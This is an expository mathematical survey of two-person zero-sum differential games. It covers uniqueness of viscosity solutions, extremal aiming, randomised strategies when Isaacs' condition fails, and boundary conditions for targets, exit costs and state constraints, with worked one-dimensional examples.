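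If v is Lipschitz in the state with constant K, the estimate for |x − y|² gives |p| ≤ 2K, so H only has to be continuous in x. For functions that are merely continuous, the Lipschitz bound on H matters. *Hamilton-Jacobi Equations and Two-Person Zero-Sum Differential Games with Unbounded Controls* (Qiu and Yong, 2018) gives an example with no players, only a velocity b(x) that is continuous but not Lipschitz, chosen so that x' = b(x) has two different families of trajectories. Following each family to time T and evaluating g there gives two viscosity solutions of −V_t − b(x)V_x = 0.

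### The game has a value

The comparison principle gives V⁻ ≤ V⁺, with or without Isaacs' condition. If φ touches V⁺ from below, then −φ_t − H⁺ ≥ 0, and so −φ_t − H⁻ ≥ 0 because H⁻ ≤ H⁺. V⁺ is therefore a supersolution of the equation for V⁻, and V⁺ and V⁻ have the same terminal values, so the principle applies.

If H⁻ = H⁺, both functions solve the same problem, so V⁻ = V⁺ and the game has a value. The proof uses only the fact that each definition leads to the equation, so there is no need to compare what the players do in the two definitions.

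As with Fleming's and Friedman's definitions, another definition of the value must agree with this one if the function it gives is bounded, uniformly continuous, equal to g at time T and a viscosity solution. Frankowska and Quincampoix used uniqueness in this way to compare the values defined by two quite different kinds of strategy, feedback and nonanticipative. Under some regularity assumptions, they proved that each value is the unique solution of its Isaacs equation. The two equations coincide under Isaacs' condition, so the values do too.

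### Small changes in the game

Let V be the value for H and g, and V̂ the value for a slightly different Ĥ and ĝ. Suppose that V̂ is Lipschitz in the state with constant K, that |g − ĝ| ≤ γ everywhere, and that |H − Ĥ| ≤ η whenever |p| ≤ K. Then

|V − V̂| ≤ γ + ητ.

To see this, consider W = V̂ + γ + ητ, which is at least g at time T. The term ητ raises −W_t by η, which is enough to offset replacing Ĥ by H. Only gradients with |p| ≤ K matter, because a smooth function that touches V̂ cannot be steeper than V̂ there. So W is a supersolution of the equation for V, and V ≤ W. Subtracting γ + ητ from V̂ gives the lower bound in the same way. Souganidis has a more general estimate, which compares the two solutions at different points and follows directly from doubling.

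If a modeller misjudges the velocity by at most η₁ and the running cost by at most η₂, the Hamiltonian is wrong by at most Kη₁ + η₂, so the value is wrong by at most (Kη₁ + η₂)τ. In the test game with g(x) = x, suppose player a's strength is 1.9 instead of 2. Then H(p) = −0.9|p| and K = 1, so the bound is 0.1τ. The values of the original and altered games are x − τ and x − 0.9τ, which differ by exactly 0.1τ.

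Optimal actions are not stable in this way. With terminal payoff −x², going left and going right from 0 are both optimal for player a. If we add κx to the payoff for any κ > 0, however small, he has to go left.

### Aiming at a set of good states

The uniqueness argument shows that a value exists but doesn't show how either player can obtain it. Krasovskii and Subbotin's method of extremal aiming shows how to do this. *A strategy-based proof of the existence of the value* (Maldonado López and Oliu-Barton, 2012) uses the method to prove that the value exists, without relying on the Isaacs equation or viscosity solutions.

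Both players can have strategies if they react with a delay. Each player divides the game into finitely many time intervals, and a player's actions on an interval can depend only on what the opponent did before it began. This removes the conflict that arises when both players react instantly, so any two strategies determine one trajectory. The inequality V⁻ ≤ V⁺ is immediate in this setting, so only V⁺ ≤ V⁻ needs a proof.

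The proof assumes that f is bounded and Lipschitz in time and state, that g is Lipschitz, and that any running cost has been rewritten as an extra state coordinate. It has three parts.

**Two trajectories that stay together.** Take two states x₀ and w₀ at time t₀ and let ξ = x₀ − w₀. Consider the one-move game in which player a minimises ξ·f(t₀,x₀,a,b) and player b maximises it. By Isaacs' condition it has a value H, and both players have optimal actions a* and b*. Now start one trajectory at x₀, where player a holds a* and player b does anything. Start another at w₀, where player b holds b* and player a does anything. The squared distance between them initially changes at the rate

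2ξ·(velocity of x − velocity of w).

Because of a*, ξ·(velocity of x) is at most H. Because of b*, ξ·(velocity of w) is at least H, up to an error of order |ξ|² from evaluating f at w₀ instead of x₀. The two copies of H cancel. After a short time h, the remaining terms give

|x − w|² ≤ (1 + Ah)|x₀ − w₀|² + Bh²,

with constants A and B that depend only on f. Without Isaacs' condition, the gap between H⁺ and H⁻ would remain and the trajectories could drift apart.

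Let ℓ = V⁻(t₀,x₀), and call a state x good at time t if V⁻(t,x) ≤ ℓ. The dynamic programming principle implies that if the state is good and player b holds a constant action, player a has controls that bring the state as close as we like to a good state at any later time.

Player a observes the state x at times spaced Δ apart. Each time, he finds the nearest good state w, forms ξ = x − w, and holds the optimal action a* of the one-move game until the next observation. This works because, by the estimate above, the real state stays close to a hypothetical trajectory that starts at w, on which player b holds b* and player a keeps the state near the good set. Over each interval, the squared distance from the good set is multiplied by at most 1 + AΔ, plus an added error of at most BΔ². After T/Δ intervals, the squared distance is at most a constant times Δ.

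At time T, the good states are those with g ≤ ℓ. Since g is Lipschitz, the payoff is at most

V⁻(t₀,x₀) + c√Δ

against every control of player b. Hence V⁺ ≤ V⁻ + c√Δ, and letting Δ → 0 gives V⁺ ≤ V⁻.

In the test game with terminal payoff −x², suppose the state starts at 0. The value is −(|x| + τ)², so the good states at time t are those with |x| ≥ t − t₀. They form two half-lines whose edges move outwards at speed 1. At the start ξ = 0 and any action is optimal. Suppose both players rest. At the next observation, the state is still 0 and the edges are at ±Δ. Player a has to pick one as his target, say the right one. Then ξ = −Δ, so a* = 1, and the state moves right at speed at least 1 whatever player b does. It is now closer to the right edge than to the left, so player a keeps pushing right as long as it is outside the good set. Having to choose a nearest point has made him commit to one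 side, and his initial rest leaves the state at most Δ from the good set.

### What the two proofs have in common

Both proofs compare the Hamiltonian at two nearby states, using a vector that points from one to the other. This vector is (x − y)/ε in the doubling-of-variables proof and x − w in extremal aiming. The Lipschitz bound limits the difference between the two values to a multiple of the squared distance between the states.

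The equation characterises V⁻ and V⁺ separately even when Isaacs' condition fails, and we can use it to test a candidate for the value without constructing strategies. Extremal aiming requires Isaacs' condition and the good set. We know the good set only once we know V⁻, so we can't use extremal aiming to compute the value. But it does give a definite rule for player a, with a guaranteed bound on the error, and the rule needs only occasional observations of the state. It also works at kinks in V, where a rule based on the gradient of V would be undefined.

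The method also works for functions other than V⁻. Maldonado López and Oliu-Barton allow any function W that is stable for player a in Krasovskii and Subbotin's sense, is lower semicontinuous in the state (so it may jump, but its level sets are closed), and is at least g at time T.

If player a aims at the level set of W, the payoff is guaranteed to be at most W(t₀,x₀) + c√Δ. Player a can therefore get a guarantee from an overestimate of the value, provided it has the same properties as W. The value is the smallest function with these properties. This agrees with the comparison principle, which states that the value is no greater than any supersolution whose terminal values are at least the terminal payoff.

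### Unbounded solutions

The terminal payoff −x² is unbounded, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. The proof used boundedness mainly to keep the maximum from escaping to infinity. For a game with bounded speed, we can replace β⟨x⟩ by a penalty χ(|x − x̄| − C(t − t̄)), where χ is 0 up to some radius and then rises steeply. Adding this penalty to the test function changes H by at most Cχ', and its time derivative contributes exactly Cχ' in the other direction. We can therefore make the penalty as steep as we like without adding any error, and nothing outside a widening region around x̄ affects the result.

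Comparison is therefore local, meaning that if u ≤ v at time T within distance Cτ of x, then u ≤ v at (t,x), however fast the functions grow elsewhere. In the test game C = 1, because H(p) = −|p|, so only the terminal payoff within distance τ of x affects the value at (t,x), as in Hopf's formula, although the state can move at speed 3. Barles (2013) accordingly notes in *An Introduction to the Theory of Viscosity Solutions for First-Order Hamilton–Jacobi Equations* that −(|x| + τ)² is the only continuous viscosity solution with terminal payoff −x².

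Equations without time have no terminal payoff to select a solution, so growth at infinity matters more. For u + H(Du) = f(x) on the whole space, with f uniformly continuous, the *User's Guide* by Crandall and colleagues proves uniqueness among functions that grow at most linearly. Some condition on growth or on the form of the equation is necessary, because |V'|² = x² has two smooth solutions, x²/2 and −x²/2 (a special case of an example in Qiu and Yong).

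### Unbounded controls

When unbounded controls make |f| unbounded, H can grow faster than linearly in p. In linear-quadratic games, for example, H is quadratic in p. Uniqueness proofs for control problems of this kind used the convexity or concavity of H, but the Hamiltonian of a game is generally neither convex nor concave.

Qiu and Yong prove comparison without it. They consider functions whose slope at x grows at most like |x|^(μ−1), where μ ≥ 1, and Hamiltonians whose rate of change in p is at most a sum of terms of the form ⟨x⟩^λ|p|^ν. They require

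λ + (μ − 1)ν ≤ 1

for each term. This rate of change is the speed at which the terminal payoff influences the value. With |p| of order |x|^(μ−1), the condition makes this speed at most proportional to |x|, so no influence can arrive from infinity in finite time.

The value must also be finite. Suppose a control of size r produces a velocity of order r^σ and incurs a penalty of r^ρ, while the payoff grows like |x|^μ. A large control can then gain about r^(σμ). Qiu and Yong require σμ < ρ for both players, so that the penalty exceeds the gain when r is large. Under this condition and some further regularity assumptions, V⁻ and V⁺ are the unique viscosity solutions of their equations in this class, and they are equal if Isaacs' condition holds.

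Linear-quadratic games have σ = 1 and μ = ρ = 2, so σμ = ρ, and their value can be infinite. We saw the value blow up at τ = 1/(3q) for x' = a + 2b with terminal payoff ½qx². Qiu and Yong use one-dimensional games of this type to show that σμ ≤ ρ would not be enough in general.

### Discontinuous running costs

If the running cost is discontinuous, the viscosity solution may not be unique, and the game may have no value. Suppose the test game has no terminal payoff and a running cost L(x) that is 0 at x = 0 and 1 everywhere else. L does not depend on the controls, so Isaacs' condition holds.

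When player a reacts, he can reach 0 within time |x| and then stay there by replying a = −b/2. Player b can prevent him from arriving sooner, so V⁻ = min(|x|, τ). When player b reacts, he can reply 1 if a ≥ 0 and −1 if a < 0. The speed |2a + b| is then always at least 1, so the state spends zero total time at 0, and V⁺ = τ.

The two values differ when |x| < τ, yet both solve

−V_t + |V_x| − L(x) = 0

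in the usual extended sense, in which the subsolution test uses the higher limiting value of L at a jump and the supersolution test uses the lower one. At x = 0, the function τ gives 1 − 1 ≤ 0 in the subsolution test and 1 − 0 ≥ 0 in the supersolution test. The other function, min(|x|, τ), has a valley there. A test function φ touching it from below has φ_t = 0, and |φ_x| − 0 ≥ 0, so it passes too. Of the two numbers, V⁺ is the more realistic, because a player with any delay cannot hold the state at a single point against an opponent who keeps moving it.

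Garavello and Soravia (2006), in *Representation formulas for solutions of the HJI equations with discontinuous coefficients*, study equations of this kind. They express the smallest and largest viscosity solutions through games in which one player can use either all causal strategies or only certain continuous ones, and they prove that a weak form of value always exists. They also show that the solution is unique and the game has a value in the usual sense when the coefficients are piecewise continuous, under a definition that must exclude isolated exceptions like the one at 0.

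## What happens when the order of moves matters?

A game can lack a value even when all its data are smooth. If the players' controls interact, Isaacs' condition can fail, and V⁻ and V⁺ then solve different equations.

### A gap that shorter time steps do not close

Let

x' = ab,

where a and b can each be only −1 or 1, and let the payoff be x(T). The state moves right at speed 1 if the players choose the same sign and left at speed 1 if they choose opposite signs. Player a wants the signs to differ and player b wants them to match. Fleming and Hernández-Hernández (2017), in *Mixed Strategies for Deterministic Differential Games*, use these dynamics as their example of a game that violates Isaacs' condition.

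In the one-move game the payoff is pab. If player b has to choose first, player a can answer with the sign that gives −|p|. If player a has to choose first, player b can answer with the sign that gives |p|. So

H⁻(p) = −|p| and H⁺(p) = |p|.

(The paper prints H⁺ as 0, which is a misprint.) The lower value solves −V_t + |V_x| = 0 and the upper value solves −V_t − |V_x| = 0, both with V(T,x) = x. The solutions are

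V⁻ = x − τ and V⁺ = x + τ.

The minimiser achieves V⁻ by always replying a = −b, and the maximiser achieves V⁺ by always replying b = a.

If time is divided into steps of length δ and player a has to announce his action at the start of each step, player b matches it, so the state moves right by δ at every step and finishes at x + τ. If player b has to announce first, it finishes at x − τ. The gap of 2τ remains however small δ is. Shorter steps make old information less useful, but the player who moves second still sees the current action. In the test game x' = 2a + b with payoff x(T), seeing that action would not help him.

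Hernández-Hernández and Sîrbu (2016), in *Zero-sum stochastic differential games without the Isaacs condition*, call this advantage informational priority. The minimiser has it in the lower value and the maximiser in the upper value. Each value is still the unique viscosity solution of its own equation, and in this example both are classical solutions. The lower equation is also the equation of the test game, so V⁻ equals the test game's value for every terminal payoff. We therefore cannot tell from the equation whether one player has an unrealistic advantage.

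Hiding the current action does not close the gap if the players follow deterministic rules. If player b knows player a's rule, he can predict the next action and match it, so player a can guarantee no better than x + τ. Similarly, player b can guarantee no more than x − τ.

### Randomised actions

Player a can make his move unpredictable by tossing a fair coin to choose between −1 and 1. If the toss is independent of player b's move, the average of ab is 0 whatever player b does. Player b can secure the same average by tossing his own coin.

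In general, replace the action a by a probability distribution μ on A, and b by a distribution ν on B. The payoff of the one-move game becomes the average

F(μ,ν) = ∫∫ { L(t,x,a,b) + p·f(t,x,a,b) } dμ(a) dν(b).

This is linear in μ and linear in ν. If A and B are compact, the sets of distributions are compact and convex, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem the order of moves no longer matters:

H(t,x,p) = max over ν of min over μ of F(μ,ν) = min over μ of max over ν of F(μ,ν).

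The randomised game thus satisfies Isaacs' condition automatically. Its Hamiltonian lies between the other two. Once player a knows ν, a single action is as good as any distribution, since an average cannot be lower than its lowest term. If player b could use only single actions, the max-min would therefore be H⁻. Allowing him to randomise can only raise it, so H⁻ ≤ H, and by the same argument H ≤ H⁺. Let V be the solution of −V_t − H(t,x,DV) = 0 with terminal payoff g. The comparison principle then gives

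V⁻ ≤ V ≤ V⁺.

If the original game satisfies Isaacs' condition, all three are equal and neither player gains by randomising.

For x' = ab we get H = 0. The equation becomes −V_t = 0, so V = x.

Bardi works out an example due to Berkovitz, x' = (a − b)² with a and b in {0, 1} and an increasing terminal payoff g. The lower, randomised and upper values are g(x), g(x + τ/2) and g(x + τ). In both examples the randomised Hamiltonian is halfway between H⁻ and H⁺ because the games are symmetric. Suppose instead that the state moves right at speed 3 if both players choose 1, at speed 1 if both choose 0, and not at all otherwise. With payoff x(T), the lower value is x and the upper value is x + τ. Player a does best by choosing 1 with probability ¼, which makes the average speed ¾ whatever player b does, so the randomised value is x + ¾τ.

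An intermediate action can sometimes replace the coin toss. If a and b can be anything in [−1, 1], the game x' = ab satisfies Isaacs' condition, because either player can choose 0 and stop the state. But intermediate actions do not always help both players. In x' = (a − b)² with a and b in [0, 1] and payoff x(T), player a can keep the speed at or below ¼ by choosing ½. Player b has no comparable action, because player a could copy any action b announced. To secure an average speed of ¼, b has to toss a coin between 0 and 1. The lower value is x, while the randomised and upper values are both x + τ/4.

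### From distributions to actual moves

The minimax theorem applies to a single instant. A player cannot randomize over a time interval by tossing an independent coin at every instant, because the resulting control would not be a measurable function of time and the state equation would have no meaning.

Fleming and Hernández-Hernández first avoid this by making the distributions themselves the controls. The state moves at the average velocity

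x' = ∫∫ f(s,x,a,b) dμₛ(a) dνₛ(b),

and they average the running cost in the same way. They call this the Law of Large Numbers game. The assumptions are the same as for V⁻ and V⁺ (compact control sets and bounded, continuous data that are Lipschitz in the state), except that f and L must also be Lipschitz in time. The game then has a value, which is V, the unique bounded Lipschitz viscosity solution of the randomised equation. But nobody in this game makes a random choice, so it remains to prove that players who draw actual actions can achieve the same number.

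In *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions*, Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix (2011) proved this for games with only a terminal payoff, under the same assumptions except that f need only be continuous in time.

They divide the time interval into subintervals. At the start of each one, both players draw a random number, independently of each other and of everything that happened before. A player's control on the subinterval can depend on his own number and on all earlier draws, but he can react only to what the opponent did before the subinterval began. As in extremal aiming, this delay allows both players to use strategies at the same time. The lower and upper values for a given partition are the sup-inf and inf-sup of the expected payoff. As the longest subinterval shrinks to zero, both values converge to V, uniformly on bounded sets of states.

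The proof follows the pattern used for V⁻ and V⁺. The values for all partitions share one Lipschitz constant, so every sequence of partitions has a subsequence along which the values converge. Buckdahn and colleagues identify the limit by inserting a test function φ into the dynamic programming principle. Given the past, the two players' current actions are independent, so the average rate of change of φ is φ_t + F(μ,ν) for some distributions μ and ν. The limit therefore solves the randomised equation. Since that equation has only one solution, the lower and upper values have the same limit along every sequence.

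Fleming and Hernández-Hernández use a simpler approximation that allows a running cost. Both players draw one action per step and hold it. For x' = ab with no running cost, fair coins are optimal at every step, and the recursion is

W(t,x) = ½W(t + δ, x + δ) + ½W(t + δ, x − δ).

The state performs a random walk starting at x. With terminal payoff x(T), the expected payoff is exactly x for every δ. With terminal payoff −x(T)², it is −x² − δτ, which tends to −x² as δ → 0. With terminal payoff |x(T)| and a start at 0, it is about 0.8√(δτ), which tends to 0 more slowly than the δτ error in the quadratic case.

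Fleming had studied such a discretisation in 1964 and identified its limit by adding a small viscosity term and letting it tend to zero. That limit is now called the viscosity solution. Krasovskii and Subbotin also obtained a value without Isaacs' condition, using randomised feedback rules and different techniques.

The randomised equation also yields strategies. In the main construction of Fleming and Hernández-Hernández, each player observes the state at the start of an interval and chooses a distribution. The player then draws m independent actions from it and uses them in turn on m equal subintervals. The average velocity over the interval differs from that of the Law of Large Numbers game by a random error of order 1/√m. For any ε > 0, each player can guarantee an expected payoff within ε of V if the intervals are short enough and m is large enough.

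The guarantee concerns an expected value, but the outcome varies very little when player a randomizes often enough. If player a tosses a fair coin 10,000 times in one unit of time and player b cannot react to a toss until the next one, the final state of x' = ab has mean x and a standard deviation of at most 0.01.

### Systems that are already noisy

In a stochastic game, random shocks also affect the state, and their size σ can depend on both controls. Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix (2014) extended their theorem to such games in *Value in Mixed Strategies for Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Games Without Isaacs Condition*. They assume that the coefficients f and σ are bounded, continuous and Lipschitz in the state. The players' draws are independent of the shocks, and each player reveals his draw only at the end of the subinterval. The lower and upper values again converge, uniformly on bounded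 sets, to the unique viscosity solution of a randomised equation, which now contains second derivatives.

In this equation we have to average σσᵀ, the covariance of the shocks, rather than σ itself. For example, if σ = ab in one dimension, then σ² = 1 whatever the players do, so coin tosses do not cancel the noise, although they do cancel the velocity ab.

Sîrbu (2013), in *On martingale problems with continuous-time mixing and values of zero-sum games*, lets the players randomise continuously without taking a limit of partitions. Each player holds a distribution over actions fixed between times that can depend on the path so far. The averaged velocity and covariance determine the probability law of the state, and he does not construct the individual random actions. The distributions then act as ordinary controls in a game that satisfies Isaacs' condition. He proves that this game has a value,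 which is the unique bounded continuous viscosity solution of the randomised equation. His theorem allows f and σ to grow linearly with the state, but in more than one dimension σ must be twice differentiable in the state.

### What randomisation assumes about timing

The opponent may know the distribution from which a player draws, but must not learn the result while he can still use it. Sîrbu points out that if one player can change his actions much faster than the other can randomise, the faster player sees each draw almost at once and can exploit it as if it were a deterministic choice. The game then has the same lower and upper values as the original game.

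We can calculate this effect for x' = ab. Suppose that player a tosses a fair coin once per interval of length δ, and that player b learns the result after a fraction θ of the interval. Until then the average velocity is 0. Afterwards player b matches the action and the velocity is 1. The expected payoff is

x + (1 − θ)τ.

This equals the randomised value if θ = 1 and approaches the upper value as θ tends to 0. It does not depend on δ, so tossing more often helps player a only if player b's reactions do not speed up in proportion.

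Keeping player a's action secret is not enough either. Player b knows his own action and can see which way the state moves, so he can work out player a's action from x' = ab. Player a is protected because he tosses again before player b can respond.

### Drawing lots for who sees whom

Hernández-Hernández and Sîrbu randomise the right to see the opponent's action instead of the actions themselves. At each step, the minimiser sees the maximiser's action with probability q, and otherwise the maximiser sees the minimiser's. Before the draw, each player prepares both an action and a rule for replying. The one-move game then has the value

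qH⁻ + (1 − q)H⁺.

They prove that, as the steps shrink, the values of the resulting games converge to the unique bounded continuous viscosity solution of the equation with this Hamiltonian. Their theorem covers stochastic games with a bounded continuous terminal payoff. It allows q to vary continuously with time, and also to depend on the state if q and σ are smooth enough. If q depends only on time, the players can replace the draws with a fixed timetable that gives the minimiser priority for the right share of each short period.

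For x' = ab with payoff x(T) and constant q, the value is x + (1 − 2q)τ, so varying q gives any number between the lower and upper values. At q = ½ this matches the value under randomised actions, but again because of symmetry. In the game with speeds 3, 1 and 0, a fair draw for priority gives x + ½τ, while randomised actions give x + ¾τ. Without Isaacs' condition, a modeller therefore has to specify who can observe what, and how quickly, before the game has a definite value.

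Uncertainty about the state can make the order of moves matter even when Isaacs' condition holds at every state. *A Differential Game with Symmetric Incomplete Information on Probabilistic Initial Condition* (2025) studies a game in which the players initially know only a probability distribution for the starting state. It therefore assumes a version of Isaacs' condition that averages over the possible states before taking the minimum and maximum. The ordinary condition does not imply this averaged one. Suppose that there are two equally likely states, that each player chooses 0 or 1, and that player a wants to minimize the cost. In the first state, the running cost is 4 if both choose 1 and 0 otherwise, so player a can guarantee a cost of 0 by choosing 0. In the second, it is 2 if both choose 0 and −2 otherwise, so player a can guarantee −2 by choosing 1. The order of moves is therefore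 irrelevant if the players know the state. If they don't, the average cost is 1 when their choices match and −1 when they differ, so each player does better by moving second.

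## What must be prescribed when the game ends at a target or a wall?

So far every game has ended at a fixed time T, with the terminal payoff as the only boundary data. But a chase ends when the pursuer reaches the evader, however long that takes. Other games end with an exit payoff when the state leaves a region, or have a wall that the state must not cross. In all these games the value still satisfies the Isaacs equation inside the region of play. The condition it satisfies at the boundary depends on what the players can do there, and sometimes the obvious boundary data have no effect.

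### Reaching a target

In the test game x' = 2a + b, let player a try to reach 0 as soon as possible while player b tries to delay him. The payoff is the capture time, so the running cost is 1. Under optimal play the state approaches 0 at speed 1, so the capture time is |x|. It does not depend on when the game starts, so the Isaacs equation reduces to

−1 + |V'| = 0 for x ≠ 0, with V(0) = 0.

The function |x| solves this problem, but so does −|x|, which would make the capture time negative. The capture time can also be infinite. If we exchange the players' strengths, so that x' = a + 2b, player b can keep the state away from 0 forever, and the capture time is infinite from every start except 0. The comparison proof then does not apply, because it subtracts one function from another.

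The Kružkov transform, named after the mathematician Stanislav Kružkov, solves both problems. It replaces the capture time V by

u = 1 − exp(−V),

which lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 when capture never happens. Since u' = exp(−V)V' = (1 − u)V', multiplying the equation for V by 1 − u gives

u + |u'| = 1.

If V = |x|, then for x > 0, u = 1 − exp(−x) and u' = exp(−x), so u + u' = 1. The case x < 0 follows by symmetry.

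The transformed value is itself the value of a game, because 1 − exp(−V) is the integral of exp(−s) from 0 to V. Player a now pays for time at a discounted rate, so a delay late in the chase costs him little. For a general game, the equation outside the target is

u − 1 − H₀(x,Du) = 0, where H₀(x,p) = min over a of max over b of p·f(x,a,b).

The term u replaces λ/t in the comparison proof. Where u − v is largest, subtracting the two viscosity inequalities bounds u − v by a difference of Hamiltonians that tends to 0. So if f is bounded and Lipschitz in the state, there is at most one bounded continuous viscosity solution that vanishes on the target. The false capture time −|x| becomes 1 − exp(|x|), which solves the equation but is unbounded.

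A continuous solution need not exist. With the strengths exchanged, the equation is u − |u'| = 1, so any continuous solution is at least 1 everywhere and cannot equal 0 at the target, where the true u jumps.

The transformed value is continuous if player a can push the state into the target from every point of its boundary, whatever player b does. If n is the normal pointing out of the target, this means that

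min over a of max over b of n·f < 0

at every boundary point, by a fixed margin. To see why, let player a use the same strategy from two nearby starts. When the first trajectory reaches the target, the second is still close to it, and player a can finish the job in a time proportional to the remaining distance. Bernhard states uniqueness among bounded uniformly continuous functions for games whose trajectories all cross the boundary of the target transversally, that is, without grazing it.

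Discounting also helps in engineering problems where a controller must reach a target while avoiding obstacles. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) constructs a discounted value that is at most 0 exactly at the states from which the controller can succeed. The discount makes this value the unique viscosity solution of its equation, and repeated dynamic programming converges to it from any initial guess.

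### Leaving a region at a cost

Let the test game take place on the interval from 0 to 1, again with running cost 1. The game ends when the state leaves the interval, with an exit cost of 0 at the left end and 5 at the right end.

Player a should run left, and the value is x. Near the right end the value tends to 1, not 5, because player a never has to exit at that end. No continuous solution can equal 0 at the left end and 5 at the right, because the equation −1 + |u'| = 0 allows no slope steeper than 1.

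Barles shows what happens to such data in a problem without choices. If the state drifts left at speed 1 and leaving costs nothing at either end, the value solves u' = 1. With a small viscosity term, the problem becomes

−εu'' + u' = 1, u(0) = u(1) = 0,

and has a smooth solution that takes both boundary values. For small ε, this solution is close to x over most of the interval and then drops to 0 in a thin layer near 1. As ε tends to 0 the layer vanishes, and with it the condition at the right end.

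The stability argument tells us which condition survives. Let smooth approximations take the exit cost g exactly on the boundary, and let a test function φ touch their limit u from above at a boundary point. The approximations have contact points nearby. If these lie on the boundary, the approximations equal g there, and if they lie inside, the approximate equation holds. One of the two cases occurs infinitely often, so in the limit either the data or the equation gives an inequality. This is a boundary condition in the viscosity sense:

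- if φ touches u from above at a boundary point, then u ≤ g or −φ_t − H ≤ 0 there, and
- if φ touches u from below at a boundary point, then u ≥ g or −φ_t − H ≥ 0 there.

At a boundary point, the inequality between φ and u has to hold only within the closed region, so more test functions qualify than at an interior point.

In the interval game, the value x equals 1 at the right end, which is below 5, so the first condition holds. The second condition requires −1 + |φ'| ≥ 0 at 1 for every function φ that touches x from below there. This holds because any such φ has slope at least 1. The function −x also solves the equation inside the interval and vanishes at the left end, but it fails the second condition, because a constant function touches it from below at 1 and gives −1.

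Barles explains the condition by dynamic programming. From a point near the boundary, either the state leaves almost at once and the exit cost determines the value, or it stays inside for a while and the equation holds as usual. In a game, the value can lie below the exit cost because the minimiser avoids a high-cost exit, or above it because the maximiser prevents a low-cost one. The second case occurs in the interval game if the players' strengths are exchanged and all costs are discounted at rate 1. Player b then drives the state to the right end, and the value is 1 + 4exp(x − 1). At the left end the value is about 2.47, although the exit cost there is zero.

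For a single controller, Barles gives a uniqueness theorem on bounded domains with a smooth boundary. It requires that at every boundary point the controller has one action that moves the state outwards and another that moves it inwards, both at some minimum speed. Then every subsolution lies below every supersolution inside the domain, even if the functions are discontinuous. This ordering may fail on the boundary. In the drift problem, both 0 and 1 are acceptable values at the right end, so one has to discard the boundary value and extend the solution from inside.

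Games need more structure. In *A differential game with exit costs*, Bagagiolo, Maggistro and Zoppello (2018) let each player steer a separate state in a separate domain. The exit cost depends on whether the minimiser, the maximiser or both leave. They assume that each player can either leave or stay at every boundary point. They also assume that, when both players are on the boundary, the exit cost if the minimiser leaves is at least the exit cost if the maximiser leaves, so leaving penalises the player who does it. With a discount and a suitable separation of the running cost, they prove that V⁻ and V⁺ are continuous and that each is the unique viscosity solution of its own equation with boundary conditions given by the exit costs. The cost of a simultaneous exit does not appear in these conditions, as *A hybrid differential game with switching thermostatic-type dynamics and cost* (2019)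 points out.

### Being forbidden to leave

A wall amounts to an infinite exit cost g, as *state constraint 問題* (2005), a short note in Japanese, explains. Suppose the minimiser must keep the state inside. With g = ∞, the inequality u ≤ g always holds, so the subsolution test imposes nothing at the wall. The inequality u ≥ g never holds, so the supersolution test requires the equation to hold there.

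Halil Mete Soner introduced this condition for control problems. *Optimal control with state space constraint I* (1986) shows that the value is the only function that is a viscosity subsolution on the open domain and a supersolution on the closed one. The paper also proves that the value is uniformly continuous under an assumption on the velocities. If the right end of the interval game is a wall, the same calculation as before shows that x satisfies the condition and −x does not. For a constrained maximiser, the value is instead a supersolution on the open domain and a subsolution on the closed one.

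The continuity proof needs care because a control that keeps the trajectory inside the wall from one starting point may take it through the wall from a nearby one. Soner modifies the control so that the second trajectory also stays inside. But Bagagiolo and colleagues observe that his modified control at time s depends on what the original control does after s. This is harmless for a single controller, who plans the whole path. In a game, the original control may be a response to the opponent, so the modified strategy would have to depend on the opponent's future moves.

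Bettiol and Rouot (2024), in *State Constrained Two Player Differential Games with Decoupled Dynamics*, construct a replacement that uses only the past. When the second trajectory needs correcting, the player steers inwards for a time proportional to the distance between the two starts, then replays the original control with that delay. A limited number of such corrections suffices, and if both games start at the same time, the distance between the two trajectories stays within a constant multiple of the initial distance.

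A game also raises a question of responsibility, since both players may have pushed the state through the wall. Buckdahn, Cardaliaguet and Quincampoix (2010), in *Some Recent Aspects of Differential Game Theory*, avoid it by giving each player a separate state and a separate wall. Several results concern such games:

- Bardi, Koike and Soravia (2000), in *Pursuit-evasion games with state constraints*, proved that a pursuit game has a continuous value if the players have enough control near the walls, and a comparison theorem under further conditions.
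- Pierre Cardaliaguet, Marc Quincampoix and Patrick Saint-Pierre proved in 2001 that a value exists without such controllability conditions, but it may jump and is in general only lower semicontinuous.
- Bettiol and Rouot allow arbitrary closed regions, including ones with corners, and velocities that jump in time. At every boundary point, some average of each player's available velocities must point strictly inwards. Both values are then locally Lipschitz. If the data are also continuous in time, a comparison theorem shows that the values are equal.

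Bettiol and Rouot use an "inner" Hamiltonian on the wall, computed using only velocities that point into the region. This Hamiltonian can jump as the state reaches the wall, and each viscosity test then uses the limiting value that makes the test easier to satisfy, as with a discontinuous running cost.

### A wall that both players can reach

If both players steer the same state, one of them must be responsible for keeping it inside the domain. The natural choice is the player who reacts to the other, which is player a in the lower value and player b in the upper value.

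Koike (1995) proved uniqueness for constrained games under boundary conditions that he derived from dynamic programming. Bettiol, Quincampoix and Vinter (2019), in *Existence and Characterization of the Values of Two Player Differential Games*, replaced his implicit controllability assumption with one that can be checked directly. For a region h(x) ≤ 0 with h smooth, the new assumption is that at every point of the wall, player a can answer each action of player b with one that turns the state back into the region, so that ∇h·f ≤ −η for some fixed η > 0.

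If the region is also bounded and the control sets are compact, V⁻ is the only uniformly continuous function with the right terminal values that is a subsolution of the equation with H⁻ inside the region and a supersolution up to the wall. If player b can always turn the state back, V⁺ is the only such function that is a supersolution of the equation with H⁺ inside the region and a subsolution up to the wall.

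Isaacs' condition no longer makes the two values equal, even if each player can turn the state back. Bettiol and colleagues give the example

x' = a + b, a in {−3, 1}, b in {−2, 2},

with the constraint x ≤ 0, running cost b − a and no terminal payoff. The game starts at 0 and lasts one unit of time. The controls enter separately, so Isaacs' condition holds.

In the lower value, player a must keep x ≤ 0. If player b always plays 2, the average of a can be at most −2, so the cost is at least 4. In the upper value, player b must keep x ≤ 0. If player a always plays 1, the average of b can be at most −1, so the cost is at most −2. Hence V⁻ ≥ 4 and V⁺ ≤ −2. Without walls, the lower value never exceeds the upper one. Here the order is reversed because the player who reacts must also respect the wall, and this constraint outweighs the advantage of seeing the opponent's move.

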